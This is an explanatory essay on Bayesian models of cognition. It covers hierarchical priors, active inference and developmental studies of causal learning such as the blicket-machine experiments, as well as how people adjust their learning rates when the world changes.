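# Can Bayesian inference over hierarchical generative models match the flexibility of biological intelligence?

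## Priors, hierarchical generative models and what flexibility means

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is the proposal that brains handle uncertainty by the rules of probability. On this view, a brain holds beliefs of varying strength about how its body and surroundings work, and revises them as the senses deliver evidence. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes perception as the brain turning general expectations about the world into a judgement of what is going on at the moment. The idea dates back to the 1860s, when Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, proposed that we perceive by working out the likely causes of our sensations. The mathematics goes back further, to an essay by the English minister Thomas Bayes, published in 1763 after his death. Bayesian theory began as a theory of how people ought to reason. Rescorla, in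 *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), describes how cognitive scientists came to use it to explain how minds actually work, including in models of perception, motor control and navigation.

A Bayesian learner has to start with a prior, and critics argue that this fixes too much in advance for the learner to be as flexible as a biological one. They conflate two limits that are distinct under Bayes' rule.

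### Bayes' rule and the two limits a prior can impose

A traveller wonders why the trains are late and considers two hypotheses. Either the printed timetable is outdated, or it is current and the service is running as usual. The *prior* is the probability the traveller gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, here 1% for the outdated timetable and 99% for the usual service. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. In this example, a train is late with probability 80% if the timetable is outdated and 20% if the service is running as usual. The *posterior* is the probability the traveller gives a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

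Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses, as Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, set it out. With two rivals the division drops out if one works in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds on the stale timetable are 1 to 99. A late train is four times as likely if the timetable is stale (0.8 against 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are 4 to 99 after one late train, 16 to 99 after two, 64 to 99 after three and 256 to 99 after four, which is a probability of 72%. A fifth would make it 91%. Ten such observations would raise even a hypothesis that began at one in a million to about 50%.

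The calculation treats each late train as independent evidence, but four delays caused by one fallen tree would count for little more than one. It also assumes that the traveller is at the station. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, so a learner that makes only such observations never moves from its prior.

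Likelihood ratios can be much larger than 4 to 1, which is one Bayesian explanation of how children learn from so few examples. Suppose someone calls three Dalmatians "feps". The word might mean Dalmatians or dogs in general. If speakers pick their examples at random from the things a word covers, the likelihood of each example is one divided by the number of such things, and the likelihood of three examples is that fraction cubed. If there were ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, three Dalmatians would favour the narrow meaning by a thousand to one. Perfors and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children aged three and four behaved much like this. They extended a new word loosely after one example, but after three they usually kept to the narrowest category that fitted.

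So evidence can overcome a low prior, but not a prior of zero. A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses to which it gives a probability above zero. Suppose a strike is causing the delays, but the traveller has no such hypothesis. The strike therefore has a prior of zero, and zero times four is still zero, however many trains are late. Because the probabilities of the hypotheses the traveller does have must still add up to one, every train the strike delays shifts belief toward the stale timetable, and the traveller ends up nearly certain of something false. Perfors and colleagues give the general result in a footnote: as data accumulate without limit, a Bayesian learner settles on whichever hypothesis in its space lies closest to the process that produced the data.

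Modellers seldom set a prior to zero explicitly, but Safron (2019) points out in *Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics* that a model's structure can do so implicitly. A graph that permits only certain links gives every other arrangement a prior of zero. This restriction also makes such models quick to learn, because they have fewer candidates to check. If a prior is inaccurate but not zero, Safron expects that enough time and observation can correct it.

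### Learning a prior: the bags of marbles

A *generative model* is a learner's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it observes. The traveller's small model consists of two possible states of the railway, their priors, and the chance of a late train in each. A *hierarchical model* is a generative model arranged in layers, where each higher layer supplies the priors for the layer below. This structure is attractive because it lets the learner learn some of its own priors.

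The philosopher Nelson Goodman supplied the standard illustration in 1955. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. Most people would now bet that the rest of the bag is black. One marble is little evidence on its own, but they have learned from the earlier bags that bags in general hold marbles of a single color.

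Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the example into a model with three levels. At the bottom is the colour mix of each bag. One level up are two numbers that describe the whole stack: β, the average share of black across all bags, and α, which is small when single bags tend to be all one colour and large when every bag resembles the average. Above these comes a *hyperprior*, a prior over the settings of other priors, which gives the probability of each value of α and β before anyone opens a bag. For known α and β, after n marbles from a new bag of which k are black, the expected share of black in that bag is

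(αβ + k) / (α + n)

If α is 1 and β is ½, then after one black marble is drawn from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is (½ + 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.75. A model whose upper level is fixed at these values gives that answer however many uniform bags it has seen. A model that also learns α infers a value close to zero after seeing ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones. At α = 0.02, for instance, the probability after one black marble is 1.01 / 1.02, or 0.99. Kemp and colleagues report 0.75 for the fixed model and 0.99 for the model that learns at the upper level.

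The upper level can also learn the opposite. If earlier bags were mixtures with between 10% and 40% black, α is high and β is near 0.25, and one black marble from a new bag barely changes the model's estimate of that bag's mix. People draw the same distinction. In an older experiment, participants imagined meeting one member of an unknown tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but gave a much lower figure for obesity, and often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. The fixed model has to give the same estimate for both traits.

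The model can also learn general knowledge before particular knowledge. Kemp and colleagues found that, with 64 marbles to draw, it learns most about the uniformity of bags by drawing two marbles from each of 32 bags. If it draws 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learns a great deal about those two but little about bags in general. If it draws one marble from each of 64 bags, it learns nothing about uniformity. General knowledge can come first because every observation bears on the upper level of the model, while only a few bear on any one bag. An abstract belief that appears very early in childhood may therefore look innate even though the child learned it.

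Some evidence suggests that children learn this way. In a training study that Kemp and colleagues modelled, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks with two examples from each of four made-up categories, whose members shared a shape but differed in size, colour and texture. When later shown an object from a new category, they matched it to an object of the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat. Children of that age do not normally do this. The model reproduces the effect, but does less well with a group who had the same training without names for the categories. These children did not use shape to match objects from new categories, although the model predicts that they should have, provided they grasped which training objects belonged together.

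### What the topmost level assumes

Learning α and β requires a hyperprior, which Kemp and colleagues specified by hand in this model. They made every value of β equally probable and built in a mild expectation that bags tend toward one colour. One could learn the hyperprior too by adding a fourth level, but that level would need its own prior. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that any such model takes its topmost prior as given. The hope is to add levels until that prior is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. This looks reasonable for the marble model, since changing the hyperprior has little effect on the predictions.

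The layers add no hypotheses to the space. They are a compact way of stating one large prior under which each bag is informative about the others. A model without layers could make all the same predictions if it were given the right prior over all the bags at once, although that prior would look very complicated. A hierarchical model can also still exclude possibilities that its categories don't cover. For example, a model whose only colours are black and white gives a green marble a probability of zero. For the shape experiment, Kemp and colleagues allowed ten possible shapes, more than the training objects used, and assumed that the model could recognise a new shape as a shape. Whether a model can add a category it lacks is a separate problem from learning its priors.

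Researchers have proposed answers to where living creatures get their highest-level priors, but the question remains unsettled. Safron suggests that the body supplies much of what others call innate knowledge. Rescorla treats the origin of priors as a gap in the science and compares filling it to biology's discovery of the genetic basis of heredity.

### Predictive processing and active inference

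*Predictive processing* is the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input with a hierarchical model and works to reduce the errors. Andy Clark, a philosopher who did much to popularize it, writes in the blog post *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* that such brains "are not cognitive couch-potatoes" waiting for the next wave of stimulation. Each layer sends the layer below a prediction of that layer's activity. The lower layer sends back the error, weighted by how reliable the signal is, and the upper layer adjusts until the error shrinks.

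The connection with Bayes' rule runs through a quantity that the brain could plausibly compute. Exact Bayesian inference divides by a sum over every possible cause, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, note that the number of calculations may grow exponentially with the number of states. The alternative is to keep a working guess, a probability distribution over causes, and improve it step by step. The score to improve is *variational free energy*, a computable upper bound on how surprising the data are under a model. Lowering it approximates Bayesian inference. It has two parts:

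free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the guess has moved from the prior (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the guess from the prior). Accuracy is the average, over the guess, of the logarithm of the likelihood; it rises as the guess fits the data better. The traveller's four late trains show the trade, in natural logarithms:

| Probability given to the stale timetable | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
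|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (belief unchanged) | 0 | −6.38 | 6.38 |
| 72% (the exact posterior) | 2.73 | −2.44 | 5.17 |
| 100% (all doubt dropped) | 4.61 | −0.89 | 5.50 |

Keeping the prior unchanged explains the data badly, and jumping to certainty moves further from the prior than four trains warrant. Free energy is lowest at the answer Bayes' rule gives, because it also equals the divergence of the guess from the true posterior plus a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, as *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) sets out. When the divergence is zero, only the constant is left, here 5.17. The brain does not know the true posterior, but it can evaluate complexity and accuracy from its own model and its input. If the distributions are bell curves, free energy reduces to a sum of squared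 prediction errors, each weighted by reliability, which is how *Perceptual multistability* (2025) connects the mathematics to predictive circuits in the cortex. A hypothesis with a prior of zero is still excluded, because putting any belief on it makes complexity infinite.

*Active inference* extends the theory to action. A creature can reduce the mismatch between expectation and input by changing the expectation or by acting to change the input. Buckley and colleagues give the example of an organism whose model prescribes a certain temperature. If the organism is too cold, changing its beliefs will not bring it to that temperature, so it must act to get warm. Some expectations therefore work as desires. The theory encodes them as probabilities called *prior preferences*, and assumes that they favour survival, perhaps because evolution has shaped them. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference*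 (2025) contrasts this with agents that maximise an external reward. An active-inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for plans expected to bring more information or outcomes the agent prefers.

### Computing as a Bayesian and behaving like one

"The brain is Bayesian" can mean that the brain carries out Bayesian inference, with priors and posteriors as real states inside it, or only that it behaves as if it did. Philosophers call the first reading realism and the second, weaker one instrumentalism. Colombo and Seriès (2012) argued that experiments on perception support only instrumentalism, because non-Bayesian algorithms can produce identical behaviour. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) gives the same reason.

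The philosopher Ned Block uses pea plants to argue that a system can behave as if it represents probabilities without doing so. Experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more root in the steady pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. Both responses fit the theory of rational choice, yet a pea plant has no nervous system and presumably represents no probabilities. Rescorla, a realist about Bayesian models, answers that nobody has built one of the pea plant that makes detailed predictions, whereas those of perception and navigation make many precise predictions that prove correct. Rescorla adds that people's estimates shift toward the average of what they have recently encountered, even without feedback. A prior that updates would explain the shift, but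 an "as if" description gives no reason to expect it. Block replies that a system able to mimic a prior might also mimic a change of prior. Rescorla grants this but asks for a model of how it would do so.

Researchers are rarely firm realists. For *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) had three large language models rate 6,858 quotations from 210 articles on a scale where 100 is full realism. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39, and those on higher cognition averaged 30. Only three articles stayed within one band of the scale throughout. The ratings depend on a single expert's codebook and sample annotations, so the gap between fields is more informative than the exact scores.

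The weaker reading, which leaves open how the brain works, is already useful for a question about flexibility. If a Bayesian model reproduces some flexible behaviour, that kind of inference is sufficient for the behaviour, even if the brain produces it differently. Failures are harder to interpret, because either Bayesian inference or the particular prior could be at fault.

### Four abilities, and a dispute about them

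*Flexibility* is a loose word. Four abilities cover most of what critics think a Bayesian mind would lack, and they come apart in practice:

- Accepting an unlikely hypothesis on evidence. The obstacle is a low prior. Experiments in which children and adults meet an unusual causal rule test this.
- Tracking change. A learner has to tell a real shift in the world from a noisy observation, and studies of people in changing environments measure how well they manage.
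- Seeking information. Two theoretical cases bear on it: the puzzle of why an agent that minimises surprise would ever leave a dark room, and a universal Bayesian agent that never explores.
- Forming hypotheses not held before. Here the obstacle is exclusion. The cases are a category for which a model has no slot, the hidden rule of a three-ball game, and the problem of deciding what is relevant in an open-ended situation.

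Unfamiliar games require several of these abilities at once, so they can test both programs that learn video games with an explicit world model and large pretrained models. A proposed general agent that learns the structure of its own model is meant to combine the abilities.

Critics argue that a Bayesian learner never discovers anything, because its designer supplies every hypothesis it will ever consider and the rule for weighing them, and the learner only shifts belief among them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the sharpest version of this argument in the 1970s. He argued that one must already be able to frame a hypothesis in order to test it, so nobody can acquire a basic concept by testing hypotheses. Critics add that a model's success depends on the modeller's skill in choosing the prior, and that a mind intent on confirming its predictions has no reason to look for what it does not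 expect. People and animals, by contrast, explore and change their minds about what kinds of thing there are.

Theorists reply that priors can be learned, as with the marbles, that curiosity follows from the mathematics once an agent scores its plans by how much it would learn from them, and that a model can revise its own structure. Perfors and colleagues answer Fodor with the example of a typewriter. In one sense a typewriter contains every document its keys could produce, including *The Tempest*, but a play that someone has typed is very different from one that someone could type. On their account, learning means bringing hypotheses from the range a mind could represent into the set it actually considers, and then testing them. Any process that added to the wider range would follow some rule, and that rule would define a still wider range. They conclude that every learner, including neural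 networks and brains, has a fixed outer limit of this kind.

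## Children and adults learning an unusual causal rule

Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Psychologists have used a toy machine to test how readily people of different ages accept an unusual rule when the evidence supports it. Four-year-olds accept such a rule on evidence that doesn't convince most adults.

### The machine and its two rules

Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, used a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on top of it. An experimenter told participants that some blocks were "blickets", which had "blicketness" inside them that made the machine go. Blickets looked like any other block, so participants could identify them only by watching what the machine did.

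The machine can follow one of two rules. A single blicket is enough to set it off under the either-block rule, while the both-blocks rule requires two at once. The both-blocks rule is the unusual one because adults tend to assume that causes work singly, although a microwave oven works in a similar way, since it has to be plugged in and someone has to press the button.

In training, participants watch three blocks (A, B and C) go onto the machine one at a time and then in pairs. For the either-block group, the machine plays whenever A or C is on it. For the both-blocks group, it plays only when A and C are on it together. Both groups see the sequence twice, with new blocks the second time.

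Everyone gets the same test, which uses three new blocks, D, E and F. The experimenter puts D on the machine alone three times and E alone once, and nothing happens. The experimenter then puts on D and F together, then all three blocks, then D and F again, and the machine plays each time. F never goes on alone.

Whether participants should conclude that D is a blicket depends on the rule. If one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, D cannot be a blicket, because it failed on its own, and F must have turned it on. If the machine needs two, D's failures on its own are not evidence against it, and D and F are probably both blickets. So the experimenters looked mainly at whether participants called D a blicket. They also asked which blocks participants would use to turn the machine on, in case adults and children used the word "blicket" differently. A baseline group took the test without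 training, to show what people assume before they have evidence about the rule.

### Results from preschool to adulthood

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, gave the task to 266 children and adolescents aged six to fourteen, and combined their answers with those of the preschoolers and adults in the earlier experiment. These are the shares who called D a blicket after both-blocks training:

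| Age | Followed the evidence for the unusual rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6–7 | 56% |
| 9–11 | 60% |
| 12–14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

The decline comes in two steps, one around the start of school and one around the start of adolescence, with no drop between ages six and eleven.

After either-block training, only 32% of the preschoolers called D a blicket, so they were not saying yes to everything. After both-blocks training, 92% chose D and 68% chose E, although each block had as many successes as failures, so they were not going by which blocks had been on the machine when it played. When the experimenter asked the preschoolers to start the machine, 84% used several blocks, while 18 of the 28 adults used just one. To check whether adults had a fixed idea about machines in particular, Lucas and colleagues replaced the blocks with flowers that might make a toy bear sneeze. None of the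 27 adults accepted the flower in D's position as a cause.

The judgments about D don't establish that the same evidence had a larger effect on younger people. Preschoolers were more likely than adults to call D a blicket whatever training they had seen, and the statistical model that best fitted the answers of all five age groups had separate effects of age and training but no interaction. The choices of blocks are better evidence, because the best model for those did include an interaction.

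In *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in Lima with 90 children aged four and five, most from low-income families, and 145 undergraduates. The table shows what share of the Lima and American participants called D a blicket (or a "flipo", the Spanish nonsense word).

| Group | No training | Either-block training | Both-blocks training |
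|---|---|---|---|
| US children | 42% | 32% | 92% |
| US adults | 8% | 11% | 25% |
| Peruvian children | 60% | 27% | 87% |
| Peruvian adults | 12% | 11% | 10% |

The children's results replicated well in a further American sample, where 80% of middle-class preschoolers and 73% of children in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, called D a blicket after both-blocks training. The Head Start children distinguished less clearly between the two rules, since 47% of them also called D a blicket after either-block training.

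The Peruvian adults' answers are harder to interpret. During both-blocks training they had watched A and C fail alone and succeed together, yet they called A a flipo only 28% of the time and C only 20%. What they saw is inconsistent with any strict version of the either-block rule. Perhaps many of them took "flipo" to mean a block that works by itself. If so, their answers about D are weak evidence of how they thought the machine worked. Their choices of blocks might have settled this, but the Spanish question differed from the English one, and Wente and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis. A purely verbal explanation is less likely for the American adults, given the blocks they chose.

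### Sharper priors

One explanation is that experience sharpens priors. A four-year-old has seen few causal systems and may find the two rules about equally plausible. An adult has met thousands of switches and buttons that work singly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the training favours the both-blocks rule by 10 to 1. These numbers are not fitted to anyone's answers:

| Prior on the both-blocks rule | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Posterior |
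|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | 0.34 |

Both learners follow Bayes' rule exactly and see the same events, but only the child comes to believe the unusual rule. The adult would need evidence favoring it by 190 to 1 to believe it with probability 0.91. On this account, the adult still reasons soundly. A sharp prior gives quick and usually correct answers in a familiar world, but it makes unusual rules harder to learn.

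Lucas and colleagues built a hierarchical model to test the idea. Its lower level concerns which blocks are blickets, and its upper level concerns how the machine works. With n blickets on the machine, the probability that it plays is

1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

where b sets roughly how many blickets the machine needs and g sets how reliable it is. If g is 10, a b of 0.5 gives a 99% chance of music with one blicket. A b of 1.5 gives less than 1% with one and 99% with two. The prior on b that best reproduced the adults' answers had a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, which leaves almost no room for a machine that needs two. For the children the mean was 1.2 and the variance 1.9, so their prior covered a wide range of machines. A model that had to use the same prior for both groups made about four times the error. Keeping the adults' prior and adding random noise to the answers it predicted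 did not reproduce the children's answers well either, which counts against the idea that children reason like adults but less carefully.

### A search that starts broad and narrows

The other explanation concerns how a learner finds hypotheses. A learner can't evaluate every possible hypothesis, so they have to sample some. A narrow search makes small changes to the current hypothesis and keeps those that help. This is efficient if the starting point is good, but it can get stuck on a hypothesis that is better than all similar ones yet much worse than a very different one. A broad search tries very different hypotheses on little evidence and wastes effort on bad ones.

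Computer scientists combine the two in a method called *simulated annealing*, after the way metalworkers heat a metal and cool it slowly to make it stronger. The program holds one hypothesis, h, and considers a rival, h′. It scores each by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, and adopts the rival with a probability proportional to

(score of h′ / score of h)^k

The exponent k starts low, when the search is "hot", and rises to 1 as it cools. If the rival scores a hundredth as well as the current hypothesis, the program adopts it about one time in a hundred at k = 1, but about one time in ten at k = ½. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas (2015), in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)*, suggest that childhood is the hot phase of human learning. Children can safely consider bad hypotheses because adults feed and protect them, while adults have to act on what they already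 know.

Raising a learner's temperature flattens the prior but also weakens the likelihood, so the learner gives less weight to each observation. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not distinguish a higher temperature from a flatter prior. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas see a hint in the baseline group, where both children and adults favoured the either-block rule without training, so children seemed to differ in their willingness to switch. But 42% of the untrained American children called D a blicket, compared with 8% of the adults, and in Peru the figures were 60% and 12%. Children's initial preference for the either-block rule was therefore weak at best, as a flatter prior would predict.

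Heat also has a limited effect when there are only two hypotheses, because raising the odds to a power below 1 moves them toward even but never past it. If the prior and the evidence together favour the either-block rule, no amount of heat will make the both-blocks rule the more probable of the two. So if children and adults start from the same prior, heat cannot by itself explain why 92% of children got the answer. For the search explanation to work, the evidence must already have been strong enough to outweigh that prior, and the adults must have failed because they stopped searching before they had properly considered the both-blocks rule.

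In *Incremental Hypothesis Revision in Causal Reasoning Across Development*, Gelpi, Prystawski and colleagues (2020) showed adults and children aged four to six evidence that at first fitted an obvious rule, such as "blue blocks activate the machine", and then contradicted it. In the "near" condition, the true rule was more complicated, but small revisions of the obvious rule led to it. In the "distant" condition, the true rule was fairly simple, but small revisions could not reach it. Adults did better in the near condition and barely revised their first idea in the distant one. Children did about equally well in both. A narrow search would produce the adults' pattern, but a prior that merely favours simple rules would not, because the rule they missed was the simpler one.

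Considering too few hypotheses can also keep a learner from seeing evidence. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) describes a task in which some blocks earn a reward and others cause a loss, depending on a combination of two features. For example, black striped blocks might cause a loss, while white striped and black spotted ones earn a reward. After one loss, adults quickly assumed that a single feature was to blame and avoided every black block, so they never discovered that some black blocks earned rewards. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule, though they took losses along the way.

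Broad search helps learners find unusual rules, but it also makes them less accurate when the rule is ordinary. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children with an average age of nine and 50 adults devised their own tests to discover a series of hidden causal rules. The children's tests were more elaborate than the adults', and their guesses were more varied and much more complex, but the children found simple rules less reliably.

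### Adolescents explaining other people

In their second experiment in 2017, Gopnik and colleagues found that the people with the strongest bias were not the most resistant to new evidence, which counts against the idea that accumulated knowledge alone makes people less flexible. Participants watched two dolls decide whether to play on two toys that looked a little risky. In one condition, one doll played on both toys and the other avoided both, which suggests that the dolls differed in character (perhaps one was brave). In another, both dolls played on one toy and avoided the other, which suggests that the toys made the difference. In the baseline condition, each doll encountered only one toy, so the evidence favoured neither explanation.

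Participants then explained each doll's action, and the experimenters scored the two explanations from 0 (both appealed to character) to 2 (both appealed to the situation). Western adults lean heavily toward character, even when the evidence favours the situation. At baseline, four-year-olds averaged 0.93, close to an even split. Adults averaged 0.38, and those aged twelve to fourteen averaged 0.24, the lowest of any age group. Yet when the evidence favoured the situation, the adolescents gave more situation explanations than either the adults or the six-year-olds, and their answers differed more from their baseline than those of any other age group.

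The same adolescents had resisted the both-blocks rule as firmly as adults. Their results therefore count equally against two explanations, that a single temperature falls steadily with age and that knowledge alone is responsible. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescence, when young people are strongly motivated to understand their peers, may bring an extra round of annealing for social matters.

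A Bayesian can still describe the pattern with priors, because a baseline measures where a prior is centred, not how firmly the person holds it. The formula for the marbles shows the difference. Suppose someone expects situations to explain 12% of actions and then sees four actions that situations clearly explain. If α, here the firmness of the prior, is 1, the estimate rises to 82%. If α is 20, it rises only to 27%. The adolescents may have had a lopsided prior that they held loosely. But experience ought to make a prior firmer, and adolescents have more of it than six-year-olds, so something other than accumulated knowledge would have had to loosen the prior. The comparison with adults is less secure than the one between adolescents and preadolescents, because the adults took the test online.

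### Priors chosen after the fact

Some critics worry about how easily a Bayesian can accommodate the adolescents. Bowers and Davis (2012) argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and goals after seeing the data until almost any behaviour looks close to optimal. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. A Bayesian model explained it with a prior that favours slow movement, though its developers said they had no direct evidence for that prior. Other experimenters then found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. Defenders of the Bayesian account replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit that finding too.

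Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that this confuses a framework with the models people build in it. Evidence can refute a particular Bayesian model, but it can no more directly refute the Bayesian framework than it can the germ theory of disease. Scientists judge frameworks by whether they keep producing successful predictions. They add that neural networks involve just as many free choices, and that in Bayesian models these choices are at least explicit. Modellers can also measure priors independently. For example, in a study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected the real distributions of the quantities involved and derived the model's predictions from them.

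In their rejoinder *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) deny having said that Bayesian models have more free choices than others. They object that a different set of priors and likelihoods would probably fit just as well, and that modellers rarely compare their models with serious non-Bayesian rivals. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that the selection of tasks is a problem for the approach, as well as the selection of models. The choice of task matters here too, because Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always beat children in the laboratory, which makes the blicket machine an informative exception.

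The blicket model is open to part of this criticism. Lucas and colleagues gave each group the prior that best fit its answers. If the adults had been flexible, the same procedure would have given them a flat prior. The researchers compared their model mostly with reduced versions of it, and for the adults, a model in which training had no effect did about as well as the full one.

The baseline group provides evidence about people's assumptions before training, which the fitted priors do not. In both countries, adults in this group were much less likely than children to call D a blicket. This is evidence for the sharper adult prior that doesn't depend on the adults' reluctance to accept the unusual rule after training.

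We can roughly estimate how much of the gap between children and adults the measured prior explains by treating the share of each group that calls D a blicket as that group's degree of belief in the both-blocks rule. Training multiplied the odds by about 16 for American children and 4 for American adults. In Peru, it multiplied them by about 4 for children and barely changed them for adults. If the groups differed only in their starting odds and interpreted the evidence the same way, the multiplier would be the same for both ages. These figures are very uncertain, with 24 to 52 people in each group, but in both countries the adults moved less than their baseline would predict. The measured prior explains part of the gap. The rest could come from a firmer commitment to that prior, a narrower search or a different understanding of the word "blicket". Testing a model that takes its priors from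 the baseline group and has no adjustable parameters would show how much of the gap remains unexplained.

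## People tracking a world that changes

The blicket machine followed one rule throughout each test, so early observations were still good evidence at the end. In most surroundings, evidence goes out of date. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a drive to work that takes longer than usual. The driver should take the same road the next day if the cause was a broken-down lorry, but look for another if roadworks have begun. The delay may be equally long in both cases, and the driver often has to choose a route without knowing the cause.

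Many psychological models reduce this problem to one number, the *learning rate*, which sets how far a new observation moves an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

The error is the observation minus the old estimate, so a learner who expects 50 and observes 90 has an error of 40. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 54, and a rate of 0.9 moves it to 86. If the 90 was a fluke and the true value is still 50, the slow learner is off by 4 and the fast one by 36. If the true value has moved to 90 for good, the fast learner is nearly there after one observation, while the slow one needs seven to cover half the distance.

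### How a Bayesian learner sets its learning rate

The best rate depends on two properties of the environment. *Volatility* is how fast the hidden state of the world changes, and *stochasticity* is how noisy single observations are. Volatility makes old observations less relevant, so it should raise the learning rate. Stochasticity makes each new observation less reliable, so it should lower it. The Kalman filter, an algorithm from 1960, applies Bayes' rule to a hidden value that drifts a little at random before every observation. Its learning rate α settles where

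α² / (1 − α) = v / s

Here v is the variance of the drift from one observation to the next, and s is the variance of the observations around the hidden value. The rate settles at 0.1 if s is 90 times v, and at 0.9 if v is about 8 times s.

A learner that doesn't know v and s has to infer them, which is difficult because both spread out the observations. The order of the observations distinguishes them. If readings of 50 and 90 are followed by 48 and 53, the 90 was probably a fluke, but if they are followed by 88 and 93, something has probably changed.

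In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had participants repeatedly choose between two options. The chances of reward stayed the same for one long stretch and kept reversing in another, and participants learned faster during the reversals. The study's hierarchical model has three layers. The lowest estimates the current chance of reward, the middle estimates volatility (how quickly that chance changes), and the top estimates how quickly volatility itself changes. A run of surprises raises the estimate of volatility, which raises the learning rate in the lowest layer.

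How the world changes matters as well as how fast. The Kalman filter assumes a steady drift, so its learning rate does not depend on the size of the latest error. If the hidden value instead stays put and occasionally jumps, a large error is itself evidence of a jump. Suppose a learner expects 50, gives a jump a 5% chance on each trial, and thinks that a jump could land anywhere from 0 to 100. Suppose also that it would move its estimate all the way to the observation if it knew there had been a jump, and a tenth of the way if it knew there had not. Bayes' rule gives roughly these results:

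| Observation | Standard deviation of the observations | Probability of a jump | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 4% | 0.14 |
| 90 | 10 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 90 | 20 | 16% | 0.25 |

A learner that treats observations as precise moves its estimate almost all the way to an observation of 90, while one that treats them as noisy moves only a quarter of the way.

### Jumps and drifts in the capture-the-beams task

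People seem to interpret the same error differently depending on how they think the world changes. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, a preprint that eLife published with its reviews in 2026, Foucault, Weber and Hunt had participants catch beams of energy from a distant star. On each trial, participants chose the width of a paddle and moved it around a ring to where they expected the next beam. A catch earned 10 points with a small paddle and 5 with a large one, and a miss lost 10 with either. The best strategy was to centre the paddle on the star's average direction and to use the large paddle when the beams were widely scattered.

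The researchers ran two experiments with 30 people in each. The star's average direction jumped at unpredictable moments in one experiment and drifted on every trial in the other. In both, the scatter of the beams switched between low and high. The researchers explained this to the participants beforehand and checked their understanding with a short quiz.

Foucault and colleagues calculated a learning rate for each trial by dividing the paddle's movement by the error. In the first experiment, where the direction jumped, participants barely responded to small and moderate errors, but large errors sharply raised their learning rates. In the second, where it drifted, their learning rates were about the same for moderate and large errors. In both experiments, they often didn't move the paddle after a very small error. A Bayesian model that assumed jumps matched the learning rates of all 30 participants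 in the first experiment better than one that assumed drift. The drift model matched better for 27 of the 30 in the second.

Participants also allowed for stochasticity. For errors of the same size, they moved the paddle less when the beams were widely scattered. But their average learning rate did not fall in those periods, because scattered beams also produce more large errors, and large errors raise the rate. Foucault and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner in the jumping environment shows the same pattern. So an experimenter who compares only average learning rates could wrongly conclude that people ignore stochasticity.

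The choice of paddle gives more direct evidence. In the experiment with jumps, participants used the large paddle on 18% of trials when the scatter was low and 49% when it was high, compared with 12% and 63% for the Bayesian model. Participants kept using the large paddle for an average of 9.6 observations after the scatter increased, but for only 2.3 after a jump in direction, about as long as it would take to find the star's new direction. This difference held for every participant whose choices the researchers could analyse. The drift model fails to reproduce this difference because it treats a jump as a lasting increase in scatter.

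These results show that people can use the right model of change once someone has described it to them. Foucault and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that people could have discovered it themselves. The researchers also gave each Bayesian model its assumption about jumps or drift. A single model for both environments would need another layer, with a prior over kinds of change. One of eLife's reviewers also objected that the researchers judged the models by how well they reproduced summary measures of behaviour, without fitting them directly to people's responses.

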